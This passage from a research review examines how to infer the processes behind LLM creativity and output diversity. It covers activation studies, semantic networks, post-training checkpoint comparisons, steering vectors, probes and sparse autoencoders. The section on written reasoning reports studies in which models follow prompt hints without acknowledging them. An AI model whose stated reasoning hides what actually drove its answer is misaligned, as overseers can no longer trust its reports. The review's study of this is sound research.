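The individual matches are weaker evidence. GPT-4o's steps did not differ significantly from human ones at temperatures of 0, 0.45, 0.6 and 1, but were significantly smaller at 0.15, 0.3, 0.75 and 0.9. A real effect of temperature would be unlikely to appear and disappear like this. With 30 lists per setting, the test may have missed differences at some of the temperatures where the steps seemed to match.

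With open models, researchers can also look for switches between categories in the activations. Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026), in *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models*, had five models of 2 to 9 billion parameters name animals. They trained a classifier to predict, from the activations just before each animal, whether that animal would start a new category. For Gemma 2 9B, the classifier scored 0.72, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the corresponding direction to the activations at layer 26 raised the share of switches from 0.29 to 0.70, and subtracting it lowered the share to 0.07. They used random directions of the same size as controls.

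A single direction that changes switching across categories is easier to explain if these models have a general process for switching, which the random walk lacks. But the sample list with the direction subtracted repeats "cow", "pig" and "goat" several times, so part of the fall in switching may come from the model becoming worse at avoiding repetition. Subtracting the direction also had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B. All of this evidence comes from naming animals, and a model may search differently when it lists uses for a brick.

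### Semantic networks and originality

Another way to infer process is to reconstruct how a group of people organises concepts. In people, flexible semantic networks, with short paths between words and few isolated clusters, are associated with more original ideas. Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026), in *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?*, tested whether this also holds for ChatGPT-4o. They compared 81 separate chats with 81 psychology students, whom they split at the median into more and less original halves.

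All participants named animals, fruits and vegetables, and listed words they associated with "building" and "notebook". Two words are close in a group's network if the same participants tend to produce both. Participants also listed alternative uses for a shoe and a fork, and two human coders rated these uses for originality.

| Measure | ChatGPT-4o | Less original students | More original students |
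|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average path length between words | 4.378 | 3.429 | 3.325 |
| Modularity (division into separate clusters) | 0.692 | 0.666 | 0.662 |
| Mean originality of all uses | 1.99 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| Mean originality of three best uses | 2.25 | 2.00 | 2.59 |
| Mean number of uses | 43.8 | 12.2 | 19.1 |

Domanti and colleagues expected ChatGPT-4o to fall between the two groups of students on both originality and flexibility. It did on originality, but its network was more rigid than that of either group. A rigid network therefore does not imply low originality in ChatGPT-4o, and we can't assume that the relationship found in people applies to it. The researchers suggest that sampling settings might compensate for the rigid network, or that the less original students lacked motivation, but their data can't test either explanation.

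ChatGPT-4o's advantage over the less original students is also fragile. Across all uses, it was just 0.03 points in the statistical model (p = 0.048). The advantage was larger for the three uses per participant that the coders rated most original, but ChatGPT-4o's top three came from more than three times as many ideas. The order of the student groups follows from the study's design, because the researchers had divided the students by originality.

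A larger difficulty is that the two networks represent different things. The students' network combines responses from 81 people with different memories, while ChatGPT-4o's combines 81 samples from what was presumably one set of weights. If the model gives nearly the same list every time, its network reflects that repetition and may show little about how the model arranges concepts internally.

### Written reasoning as evidence

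Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It looks like a direct record of process. A model taking the DAT might write that it rejected "fern" because "moss" was already on the list. Creativity researchers often prevent such comments. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) instructed models to write only their proposed uses, because explanations of word choices had "muddied the data".

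Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as a path from the prompt, through the written text, to the answer. In unfaithful reasoning, the prompt also affects the answer by a route that bypasses the text. The text may then be plausible, and even agree with the answer, without showing how the model computed it.

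Researchers expose such bypasses by putting hints in the prompt. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews studies in which models often followed a hint but did not mention it in their reasoning. It also cites evidence that models can continue to reason long after they have settled on an answer, but it cites other work in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do the task. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models acknowledged hints significantly more often than other models. Acknowledging a hint is a limited form of faithfulness because a model can mention one influence and omit the rest.

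*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four tests of whether a model uses its written reasoning. Researchers can ask for an answer without reasoning, insert mistakes into the reasoning, paraphrase it, or replace it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same despite the filler or a mistake, it probably did not depend on the written reasoning. A paraphrase should leave the answer unchanged if the model relies on the meaning of its reasoning rather than the exact wording.

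*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, describes a more specific test. Researchers change the factor described as decisive in the model's reasoning and check whether the answer changes accordingly. In the DAT example, a researcher could require a different word in place of "moss" and see whether "fern" becomes more common over many lists. The researcher would also need to replace a word not mentioned in the reasoning. If both replacements had the same effect, the stated reason would explain the answer no better than the unmentioned word.

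Written reasoning seems to affect creative output. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models reasoning step by step in the role of ordinary people produced 240 unique combinations of idea categories, while human participants produced 196. Asking people to reason in the same way did not make their ideas more diverse. But text can influence an answer without correctly describing what caused it. For example, a paragraph about oceans and courtrooms may make a list of ideas more varied just by putting those words in the context. Suppressing the reasoning, as Karouzos and colleagues did with Olmo 3, tests whether the output depends on the text, but not whether the text is accurate.

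### How far behaviour can support a claim about process

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) argue in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that a system's successful output is never enough to attribute a particular process to it. LAPITHS is their framework for judging claims that AI systems think as people do. They use the term "ascription fallacy" for explaining a system's answers with a theory of human thought merely because people give the same answers.

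The main example is Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. One of its tests is a game in which players choose a rocket, land on one of two planets and then choose an alien who may give them treasure. The measure of fit is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model assigns to each human choice. Lower values are better, and random guessing between two options gives 0.693. Centaur scored 0.51, which means it typically assigned a probability of 60 percent to the choice the person made.

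Da Pelo and colleagues then gave general-purpose models a file of game outcomes to consult. The best, Llama 4 Maverick, scored about 0.54, or 58 percent, without any training on human choices. The comparison with Centaur is approximate, because they estimated these probabilities from repeated answers, whereas Centaur's came directly from the model. The file also listed what each alien would give in the current round, which human players could not know, so Llama 4 Maverick came close to Centaur's fit using a procedure very unlike the players' own.

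LAPITHS still counts behaviour as partial evidence. Half of its overall score depends on whether a system has the mechanisms that a cognitive theory requires, a quarter on the system's range of abilities, and a quarter on how well it matches human performance. Centaur scored 0.96 for performance but 0.17 for mechanisms, and 0.42 overall. Scoring creativity the same way would require an agreed list of the mechanisms behind it. The dispute over foraging and random walks suggests that psychologists have no such list even for naming animals.

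The opposing view is that a rich enough pattern of behaviour can favour one explanation over another. Evans's new names are one example, and a control experiment by Da Pelo and colleagues is another. When they removed the current round's outcomes from the file, Llama 4 Maverick's score rose to 0.669, close to the score for guessing. This purely behavioural test showed that the model had relied on those outcomes.

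The two views are compatible if the claim is about relative odds. Suppose that the reciter, the comparer and the field program are initially equally likely explanations of a DAT list, and that the list avoids "verdict" after "lawyer". If the reciter had a 0.1 probability of producing this result and the other two each had a 0.9 probability, the reciter's probability of being the right explanation would fall from 33 percent to 5 percent. A second, independent test with the same probabilities and result would reduce it to 0.6 percent. Repeating such tests would leave the comparer and the field program equally likely, because both predict the same result. Only a test for which they predict different results, such as "referee" after "judge", or direct evidence from the activations could distinguish them.

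## Tracing a difference to a stage of training

When a developer releases the checkpoints saved between the stages of post-training, researchers can compare a model with its own earlier versions and see when a difference appeared. They give every checkpoint the same prompts, draw the same number of answers at the same settings and apply the same measures. With D for diversity, the loss at a stage, as a share of what the base model had, is

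loss = (D before the stage − D after the stage) / D of the base model

If diversity falls from 0.50 to 0.30 during supervised fine-tuning and then to 0.25 during preference optimization, the first stage has removed 40 percent of the original diversity and the second 10 percent.

The method requires only outputs, but they must come from every intermediate checkpoint, and most developers don't release those checkpoints. The Allen Institute for AI releases them for its Olmo and Tülu models, so most studies of this kind use those two families.

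### Three lineages of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, all descended from one base model. The Think lineage learns to write out its reasoning before it answers. It was fine-tuned on about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then trained with preference optimization and reinforcement learning. The Instruct lineage goes through the same three stages but learns to answer directly. Its 2.2 million fine-tuning examples came from more sources, including several versions of GPT. Six RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

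Each checkpoint gave 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6. The 15 tasks included summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions of value, most of them with about 500 prompts. The researchers removed any written reasoning before measuring, so the scores describe final answers only. Averaged over the tasks, semantic diversity (the mean embedding distance between answers) changed as follows, in percent of the base model's diversity:

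| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

Think and Instruct ended with almost the same diversity, but Think had much less than Instruct after fine-tuning. The absolute drops during preference optimization therefore exaggerate the contrast between them. Preference optimization removed about 11 percent of the diversity that remained after fine-tuning in Think, and 37 percent in Instruct.

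The averages also combine tasks with very different results. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Instruct lost 73 percent of its diversity at fine-tuning, but it lost only 8 percent on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, preference optimization raised Instruct's diversity by 21 percent of the base level, and reinforcement learning then removed 37 percent. A claim that one stage causes the narrowing is therefore incomplete without the task as well as the model.

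### More varied words, more similar stories

On the story-writing task, Think's semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.24 at supervised fine-tuning and ended at 0.20. The Vendi score, the effective number of distinct answers among the 16, fell from 6.9 to 2.6. Although lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80, the 16 stories were rather similar in meaning.

Part of the lexical rise comes from the sampling settings. The base model's lexical score on stories was higher, at 0.36, with its recommended settings, which include a temperature of 1. This is probably because base models repeat themselves more at low temperatures. Think's score is still more than twice that. The base model's semantic diversity was also slightly higher at those settings, at 0.59, so temperature does not explain the loss of semantic diversity.

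OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, acting as judge, preferred Think's story to the base model's in 97 percent of comparisons. The RL-Zero models kept all of the base model's diversity on stories and won about half of their comparisons, as expected, since their training never rewarded storytelling. Model judges are unreliable when two answers are close in quality, but a gap this wide is harder to dismiss. Because the judge compared only one story from each model at a time, its preferences didn't account for whether a model's 15 other stories were similar. Some of the base model's variety may also have come from text that strayed from the prompt. If so, the fall from 0.54 to 0.20 overstates the loss of usable ideas.

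### Answers without the written reasoning

Think's written reasoning could narrow its answers, for instance by settling on the same plan every time. If so, removing the reasoning should restore diversity. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty reasoning block at the start of each response, which made the model answer immediately. On GSM8K, diversity went from 0.051 to 0.052, while accuracy dropped from 93 to 75 percent. They concluded that the narrowing is in the weights and that suppressing the reasoning does not restore diversity on any task.

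Their own scores support this for most tasks but not all. They acknowledge that stories are an exception, where diversity rose from 0.199 to 0.245, recovering about 13 percent of what Think had lost. They suggest that reasoning imposes narrative templates. Diversity rose much more for summaries. For Reddit posts, it doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. For news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, it rose from 0.091 to 0.220, compared with 0.279 for the base model.

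The summaries also got worse. Think's win rate against reference summaries fell from 38 to 13 percent on the Reddit posts and from 98 to 50 percent on the news articles. The added variety may therefore come from summaries that fail in different ways. The study cannot rule this out because it filtered answers by quality only on tasks with checkable answers.

Suppression also puts Think in a situation its training did not prepare it for. Hybrid models, which let the user switch reasoning off, allow a less disruptive test. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of 96 categories, such as a tree or a tool, and measured how improbable each model's answers were given those of all the others. Of the 25 hybrid models, 22 gave more conventional answers with reasoning on. The average difference was 0.56 bits, which makes the typical answer about one and a half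 times as probable. This shows that reasoning can make answers more conventional in models other than Olmo. It does not contradict the Olmo result on mathematics, because Parikh measured agreement with other models, not variety within one.

### Fewer errors or fewer right answers

Post-training also makes models more accurate, and this alone can reduce diversity, because wrong answers differ in many ways. Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects on six tasks with checkable answers. For prompts with at least two correct answers, they computed the mean distance among all 16 answers and among only the correct ones. On GSM8K, the base model scored 0.172 on all answers and 0.135 on correct ones, while Think scored 0.051 and 0.050. Diversity fell by 0.121 overall and by 0.085 among correct answers. Dividing the second drop by the first gives a simple estimate that 70 percent of the loss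 is narrowing among correct answers and the rest comes from the removal of errors.

The published shares are 57 to 64 percent for mathematics, 83 percent for IFEval (a test of instructions with checkable constraints), 38 percent for MBPP (a set of short Python problems), and under 10 percent for HumanEval. These do not match the simple ratio, which gives about 65 percent for MBPP, so the exact shares are uncertain. In both calculations, most of the loss on IFEval is narrowing among correct answers, and most of the loss on HumanEval is the removal of errors.

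The two averages also cover different problems. Only about a fifth of the base model's attempts on MBPP were correct, so the problems on which it had two correct answers were probably the easier ones. Think's average includes more of the hard problems. Averaging only over problems that both models solved at least twice would remove this bias.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, avoided embeddings altogether by using problems for which a program can both check a solution and identify which solution it is. One example is colouring a graph that has six valid colourings. If q(c) is the share of correct answers that use solution c, their measure is

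diversity = 1 − Σ q(c)²

This measure is the probability that two randomly chosen correct answers use different solutions. It is 0.83 when six solutions are equally common. If one solution accounts for 90 percent of the correct answers and the other five account for 2 percent each, it is 0.19, even if the model always answers correctly.

They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 by reinforcement learning with three algorithms on five kinds of problem, and this measure fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. The model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 afterwards. Reinforcement learning can therefore substantially reduce the variety of correct answers, even though it accounts for little of the average loss in Olmo 3.

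Stories have no correct answer, so neither method applies to them directly. The closest equivalent would be to compare diversity among stories that human raters consider equally good.

### What the comparison of lineages can establish

Karouzos and colleagues attribute where in training the loss occurs to the composition of the training data, since Think and Instruct had the same kinds of training on different data. But Instruct's fine-tuning started from Think's fine-tuned checkpoint, not from the base model. The 38 percent loss in the table is therefore the net result of two rounds of fine-tuning, a loss of 62 percent followed by a recovery of 24 percentage points. On stories, diversity fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.24 after Think's fine-tuning, then rose to 0.28 after Instruct's.

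Instruct's fine-tuning increased diversity on average, so supervised fine-tuning does not always reduce it. We don't know what the Instruct data would have done to the base model. The two fine-tuning datasets differ in the number of teachers, the presence of reasoning and the kinds of task, and the preference data differ too. To isolate the effect of the number of teachers, one could fine-tune copies of the base model on the same prompts, with answers from two teachers in one case and ten in the other, and keep the length and format of the answers the same. Karouzos and colleagues leave direct changes to the data for future work.

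Their claim that inference-time changes alone cannot address the loss is also broader than their test, which changed only the reasoning format. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that tuned models can state a distribution of answers but fail to reproduce it when sampled repeatedly. A program could draw from the stated distribution instead, so some of the variety missing from ordinary sampling may still be accessible.

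Even where the conclusion about the weights holds, it doesn't show which components are responsible. They could be attention heads or MLP blocks in any layer, and patching between checkpoints could help to distinguish these possibilities. Researchers can also narrow down when the change happened within a stage. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) studied failures to follow instructions using eight checkpoints from Think's supervised fine-tuning. Measuring diversity at the same eight checkpoints would show whether it falls suddenly or gradually.

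### Whether the stage is the same in other models

In several studies, the largest drop in output variety came at supervised fine-tuning. Parikh measured the entropy of each checkpoint's one-word answers, which is higher when the answers are spread more evenly. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1, entropy fell from 3.19 to 1.35 bits at fine-tuning, then to 1.09 over the two later stages. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 also had their largest drop at fine-tuning. Part of the drop reflects learning to give an answer at all, because a base model does not reliably answer questions.

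In other results, the loss of diversity occurs at different stages. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and preference optimization reduced it. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) compares answers of matched length from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 and reports a significant fall in diversity at every stage, including reinforcement learning.

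The stage most responsible for a difference can even change with model size. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured Olmo 2's branching factor, roughly the number of plausible continuations at each token, on stories. In the 7-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning reduced it by 42.3 percent and preference optimization by 20.5 percent. In the 13-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning reduced it by 14.9 percent and preference optimization by 25.6 percent. The two models belong to the same family and did the same task, so these results rule out a general rule about which stage is most responsible.

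### Whether fine-tuning creates the preference

A loss of creativity that appears during fine-tuning may originate earlier. Fortier, Chen and West argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) that base models already have preferences for particular images and that fine-tuning reveals and strengthens them. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the test topics. The model still developed a favourite image for four of the five topics, including the river for time.

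They then added one metaphor per topic to the training data. When the metaphor used the image that the model already favoured, that image accounted for 48 to 92 percent of the answers. When it used the model's sixth most common image, that image accounted for 1 to 12 percent. A metaphor comparing time to a sandwich had no visible effect, and 48 percent of the answers still mentioned a river. But five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor taught the model to use it. The paper's conclusion that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but cannot introduce it is therefore too strong, especially since real training sets may repeat a pattern many times.

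Prompting the base models gives more direct evidence. When the prompt only introduced a metaphor about time, Llama's completions ranged from rubber bands to worms. When "Sure! Happy to help." preceded the introduction, 87 percent compared time to a river. With the same prompt, the base versions of Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B compared time to a thief in 85 and 76 percent of cases, respectively. A few words imitating an assistant were enough to narrow the completions without any change to the weights.

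Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, found a similar pattern in random choices, such as picking a digit. They gave 100 lead-ins to checkpoints of Olmo 2 7B and Tülu 3 8B. The base models' preferred numbers varied with the lead-in. After supervised fine-tuning, nearly all the lead-ins produced the same distribution, which closely matched the base model's distribution for one of them. Picking the best match out of 100 guarantees some resemblance, but does not explain why the tuned model's answers stopped depending on the wording. For metaphors about time, the researchers found no matching base distribution.

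Parikh tested base models for existing preferences without sampling, by reading the probabilities they assigned to about six popular answers in each category. The base models already ranked the most popular answer first in 56 to 68 percent of categories, compared with 17 percent by chance, and fine-tuning did not raise that share. When asked to pick any word, however, the base version of Olmo 3.1 32B never chose "serendipity" in 199 valid answers. After supervised fine-tuning, it chose "serendipity" in 14 percent of answers, more often than any other word, and later training stages reduced this to 2 percent. Fine-tuning may reveal most preferences but create a few, or the base model may favour "serendipity" only under a prompt that Parikh did not try.

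### Competing explanations of the training effect

Supervised fine-tuning could make answers less varied because each prompt comes with one reference answer. *TMS* (2026) explains that raising the probability of that answer lowers the probability of other valid ones. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can raise or lower diversity towards that of its target data. Instruct's recovery of diversity fits this finding, and so does Think's loss if its two teachers write similarly.

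Human preferences may add a bias of their own. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also describes work from 2025 by Zhang and colleagues, who found that annotators favour answers that a base model considers likely, even among answers matched for correctness. They call this typicality bias. Its effect is easy to calculate for the standard form of preference optimization, which rewards preferred answers and penalizes departures from the starting model. If p(y) is the starting probability of answer y, r(y) its reward and β the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

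new probability ∝ p(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

If annotators' taste for typical text adds α ln p(y) to the reward, the trained model's probability for an answer depends on the starting probability raised to the power 1 + α/β. For example, if α equals β and one of two answers that annotators consider equally good starts out three times as likely as the other, training raises the odds in its favor from 3:1 to 9:1.

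This account explains a loss of diversity during preference optimization, but Think lost most of its diversity earlier. The bias could still have reached Think through its teachers, which had also been post-trained. We cannot tell from the lineages whether this happened.

D'Aliberti and colleagues propose that reinforcement learning reduces diversity through a feedback loop. Every correct solution earns the same reward, but the model is trained only on the solutions it produces. A solution that is slightly more common early on is therefore reinforced more often and becomes more common still, while a rare one eventually stops appearing. To break the loop, the researchers stored one example of each correct solution found during training and trained the model on all of them equally. Both accuracy and diversity rose across three model sizes. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of checkpoints,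 because the researchers changed one part of the training and compared the results with matched runs without the change.

Tracing a repeated idea to particular training documents is harder. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four small models, including a 7-billion-parameter Olmo reasoning model. Lighthouses appeared in 51 percent of the stories and a character named Elias in 26.5 percent. At least one of eleven such words appeared in 88 percent of the stories, but the words were rare in published fiction and in Olmo 3's pretraining data. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in its post-training data contained any of them.

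The share of stories with these words was 3.0 percent in the supervised fine-tuning data, 8.0 percent in the preferred answers for preference optimization and 10.9 percent in the reinforcement learning data. The later stages are therefore plausible sources of the lighthouses, although Think had lost most of its story diversity before those stages. Generating stories from the intermediate checkpoints would show when the lighthouses became common, but Hamilton and Mimno did not do this. Retraining the model without the 3,053 stories would show whether those stories cause the lighthouses.

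## Finding directions and features linked to creativity

Comparing checkpoints can show when a model's output became less diverse, but not what changed inside the model. To study that, researchers often start by searching the activations for a direction that separates creative output from plain output. They can use this direction to score text. They can also test whether it causes creative output, which scoring does not do, by adding it to the activations while the model writes and seeing whether the text becomes more creative.

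### The contrast method

The usual procedure is to run a model on n prompts that ask for creative writing and m prompts that ask for plain writing, and to record the activations at one layer. The contrast vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = (1/n) Σ h(creative) − (1/m) Σ h(plain)

Here h is the activation vector for a single prompt. *Selective Steering* (2026) describes the method as including a step that divides v by its length to give a direction d of length 1.

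Each activation vector in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose two creative prompts produce (4, 5) and (6, 7), which average (5, 6), and two plain prompts produce (1, 1) and (3, 3), which average (2, 2). Then v is (3, 4), its length is 5, and d is (0.6, 0.8).

To score a text, one averages cos(h, d) over its tokens. To steer the model, one replaces h with

h + α × d

where α sets the strength. A token with the activation (2, −1) scores 0.18. Steering with a strength of 3 moves it to (3.8, 1.4), which scores 0.84. The rise is pure arithmetic, because steering adds the same direction that the score measures. A higher score at the steered layer is therefore no evidence that the text has become more creative.

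### Prompts, tokens, layer and strength

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) compares the common versions of the method. Activation Addition subtracts one prompt's activations from another's and adds the result at one token. Contrastive Activation Addition takes the difference at the last token of each prompt, averages it over many pairs of prompts, and adds the average at every generated token. Representation Engineering uses the first principal component of the differences, the direction along which they vary most.

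A vector computed from a single pair of prompts captures everything that distinguishes them, including their topics. Averaging over many pairs cancels accidental differences but not systematic ones. If every creative prompt mentions danger and no plain prompt does, the vector will still partly represent danger, however many pairs are averaged.

The result also depends on which tokens the activations come from. Activations at the last token of the instruction are unaffected by the answer's length, but they exclude anything the model computes while writing. Averaging activations over the answer includes that later computation, but the average also reflects the answer's length and subject. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) builds its creativity vector from averaged activations and compares it with a vector for hallucination.

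The best layer to steer is usually a compromise between early and late. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2024) found in *Steering Large Language Models to Evaluate and Amplify Creativity* that changing the early layers of Llama 3 8B could make its text meaningless, while changing the last layers had little effect. In other experiments, steering late layers has had a large but unhelpful effect. A vector added near the end passes through little further computation, so it can favour particular output words without changing how the model arrives at them.

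Steering strengths are hard to compare across studies. In the example above, adding v once is the same as adding d with a strength of 5. The same strength is also a larger relative change in a layer whose activations are small. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) addresses this by matching methods on how far they shift the next-token probabilities, and by tuning the strength on examples separate from the test set. Such matching is especially important in creativity research, because a strong push in any direction can make word choice more random and so inflate scores on the Divergent Association Task (DAT). A random vector that shifts the probabilities equally far would be a suitable control.

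### An early creativity direction

A December 2024 study by Olson and colleagues was an early attempt to find a creativity direction. They took 500 prompts from a public collection for creative writers and had GPT-4o rewrite each one to remove the creative aspects. They then computed the contrast vector at layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, scaled it to length 1, and steered with a hand-chosen strength of 3.

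When Llama models rated the resulting stories from 0 to 9, they often gave stories of every kind about a 7. But the cosine score was higher for stories from the creative prompts, and for stories from plain prompts with steering, than for stories from plain prompts alone. The arithmetic effect described above may explain part of the result for steered stories. The result for the creative prompts is more informative, because no one had added the vector there and the prompts were not the ones used to build it.

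A human annotator and two Llama models compared pairs of stories from the same plain prompt, one steered and one not, and chose the more creative. Llama 3 70B performed about as well as the annotator, with agreement above 70 percent, while Llama 3 8B did poorly. This indicates that steering changed the stories in a way that readers noticed. The paper's abstract states that the cosine score corresponds strongly with human judgment, but this comparison did not test whether people find higher-scoring stories more creative. That would require human ratings of many unsteered stories.

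Readers may also have been responding to something other than creativity. One published example is about survivors of an apocalypse who take advice from a Magic Eight Ball. Without steering, the model discussed the premise and asked the user what it might mean. With steering, it told a story about a leader who consults the ball. Readers would probably judge the story more creative, but the vector may only have switched the model from conversation to fiction.

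The study did not measure output diversity either. To compare layers, Olson and colleagues asked the model for a boring story about an ordinary town, steering at a different layer for each of four stories. All four took place in a town called Oakdale. Four stories are too few for a firm conclusion, and the prompt asked for a boring story, but a model can write livelier stories while still making the same choices each time.

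### Creativity or drama

A more basic problem is that the vector may encode drama as much as originality, because all five published prompt pairs remove conflict or surprise along with creativity. In one pair, the creative prompt begins "Some days, I think I am dying" and the plain version begins "Some days, I think I am tired". In another, a space tanker crashes and spills its cargo in the creative version and delivers it without incident in the plain one. In a third, people on a beach are angry at the visitors in their sacred waters in the creative version and indifferent to them in the plain one.

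The pairs differ in other ways too. The plain version is longer in four of the five pairs, and in one of them it has 15 words while the creative version has two. GPT-4o wrote all the plain versions and none of the creative ones. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that their notion of creativity is closely tied to creative writing and its usual subjects, but this caveat does not cover the difference between originality and drama within creative writing.

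Varying the two independently would separate them. This requires four kinds of prompt, shown here with invented average activations in which the first number follows originality and the second follows drama:

| | Conventional | Original |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic | A man with a month to live makes peace with his family. (2, 6) | A man with a month to live trains a parrot to replace him. (5, 6) |
| Calm | A tired man goes to bed early. (2, 2) | A tired man goes to bed early and rents out his spare hours. (5, 2) |

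Contrasting only the dramatic original prompts with the calm conventional ones gives (3, 4), the same vector as before. Along this direction, the conventional deathbed story scores 0.95 and the calm original story 0.85, which is the wrong order for a measure of originality. Subtracting the conventional prompts from the original ones within each row gives (3, 0) in both rows. Along that direction, the deathbed story scores 0.32 and the calm original story 0.93.

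A real model has no single number labelled "originality", and the two rows might give different vectors. If those vectors pointed in very different directions, the model would have no single originality direction that applied to both kinds of story. Human raters would also have to confirm that the prompts in each row differ in originality but not in drama, and the prompts should have the same author and similar lengths.

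Another solution is to keep the prompt fixed and vary only the answer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) builds its contrasts by attaching two opposite answers to the same question. For the Alternative Uses Test (AUT), one could ask for uses of a brick and contrast "build a garden wall" with "grind it into pigment". Both answers are about the same object, and neither is dramatic.

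A logic experiment shows that a confounded steering vector can be very misleading. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) tested Llama 3.2 1B on whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The model almost always answered that it followed, so it got nearly all the valid inferences right and missed all 4,957 contradictions. Yuan and Vlachos built a steering vector from the difference between the model's successes and failures, which was also largely the difference between valid inferences and contradictions. Applying the vector only to contradictions raised accuracy on them from 0 to 100 percent.

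When Yuan and Vlachos applied the vector to inferences that the model already handled well, accuracy fell from 99.6 to 40.4 percent, because the model began labeling these as contradictions too. Success and failure had coincided with the two labels, so the vector had captured a preference for one label. Accuracy still fell to 44.2 percent when they used the first principal component instead of the mean difference. They suggest testing whether it helps to balance the labels within each group, or to remove the part of the vector that acts directly on output words.

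The same check would work for creativity. A researcher could apply the vector to a task where the model is already inventive and drama doesn't help, such as finding uses for a brick. If the answers turned to weapons and collapsing buildings without becoming more original, the vector would mostly encode drama. Applying a vector to a new task is a demanding test, though. *CreativityNeuro* reports that activation steering transferred poorly to the AUT, while its own weight changes raised originality there.

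### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from the activations. The common form, which *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) applies at the last token of a sentence, is logistic regression:

p(creative) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Training chooses the weights w and the constant b so that creative examples receive high probabilities and plain ones low probabilities. It usually also penalizes large weights, because a probe can easily fit noise. With 4,096 numbers per activation and only 1,000 examples, a linear probe can typically separate two groups perfectly even if the labels are random, so only its accuracy on new examples is informative.

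An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it, as *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out. For example, a probe might identify creative stories by their length, while the model's choice of plot depends on something else.

In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) combined probes with an intervention. They trained probes on attention heads to predict whether a model's solution to a programming problem would be divergent. A solution's divergence score is the share of its techniques that appear in none of the roughly 30 human solutions to the same problem. Probes on heads in early layers generally predicted divergence best.

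The researchers then amplified the five layers with the strongest correlations and suppressed the five with the weakest. Divergence scores rose in Llama and Qwen-Coder models, and the share of correct solutions that met all the constraints did not fall. The second result is important because the divergence score also counts techniques in programs that fail. The experiment provides causal evidence about whole layers. Amplifying a layer strengthens everything it adds to the residual stream, so the experiment does not show that the heads matter because of the information the probes detected.

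### Sparse autoencoders

Contrast vectors and probes look for a property that the researcher has named in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large collection of directions from the activations, and the researcher tries to interpret them afterwards. It has an encoder, which turns an activation vector x into a longer list of feature activations f, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild x from the list. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the equations:

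f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

In these equations σ is usually a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, unlike the σ in the probe. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and x̂ is a sum of these directions weighted by the feature activations. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |f(i)|

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors. The second penalizes feature activity, so that only a few features are active at a time. Some versions replace this penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features.

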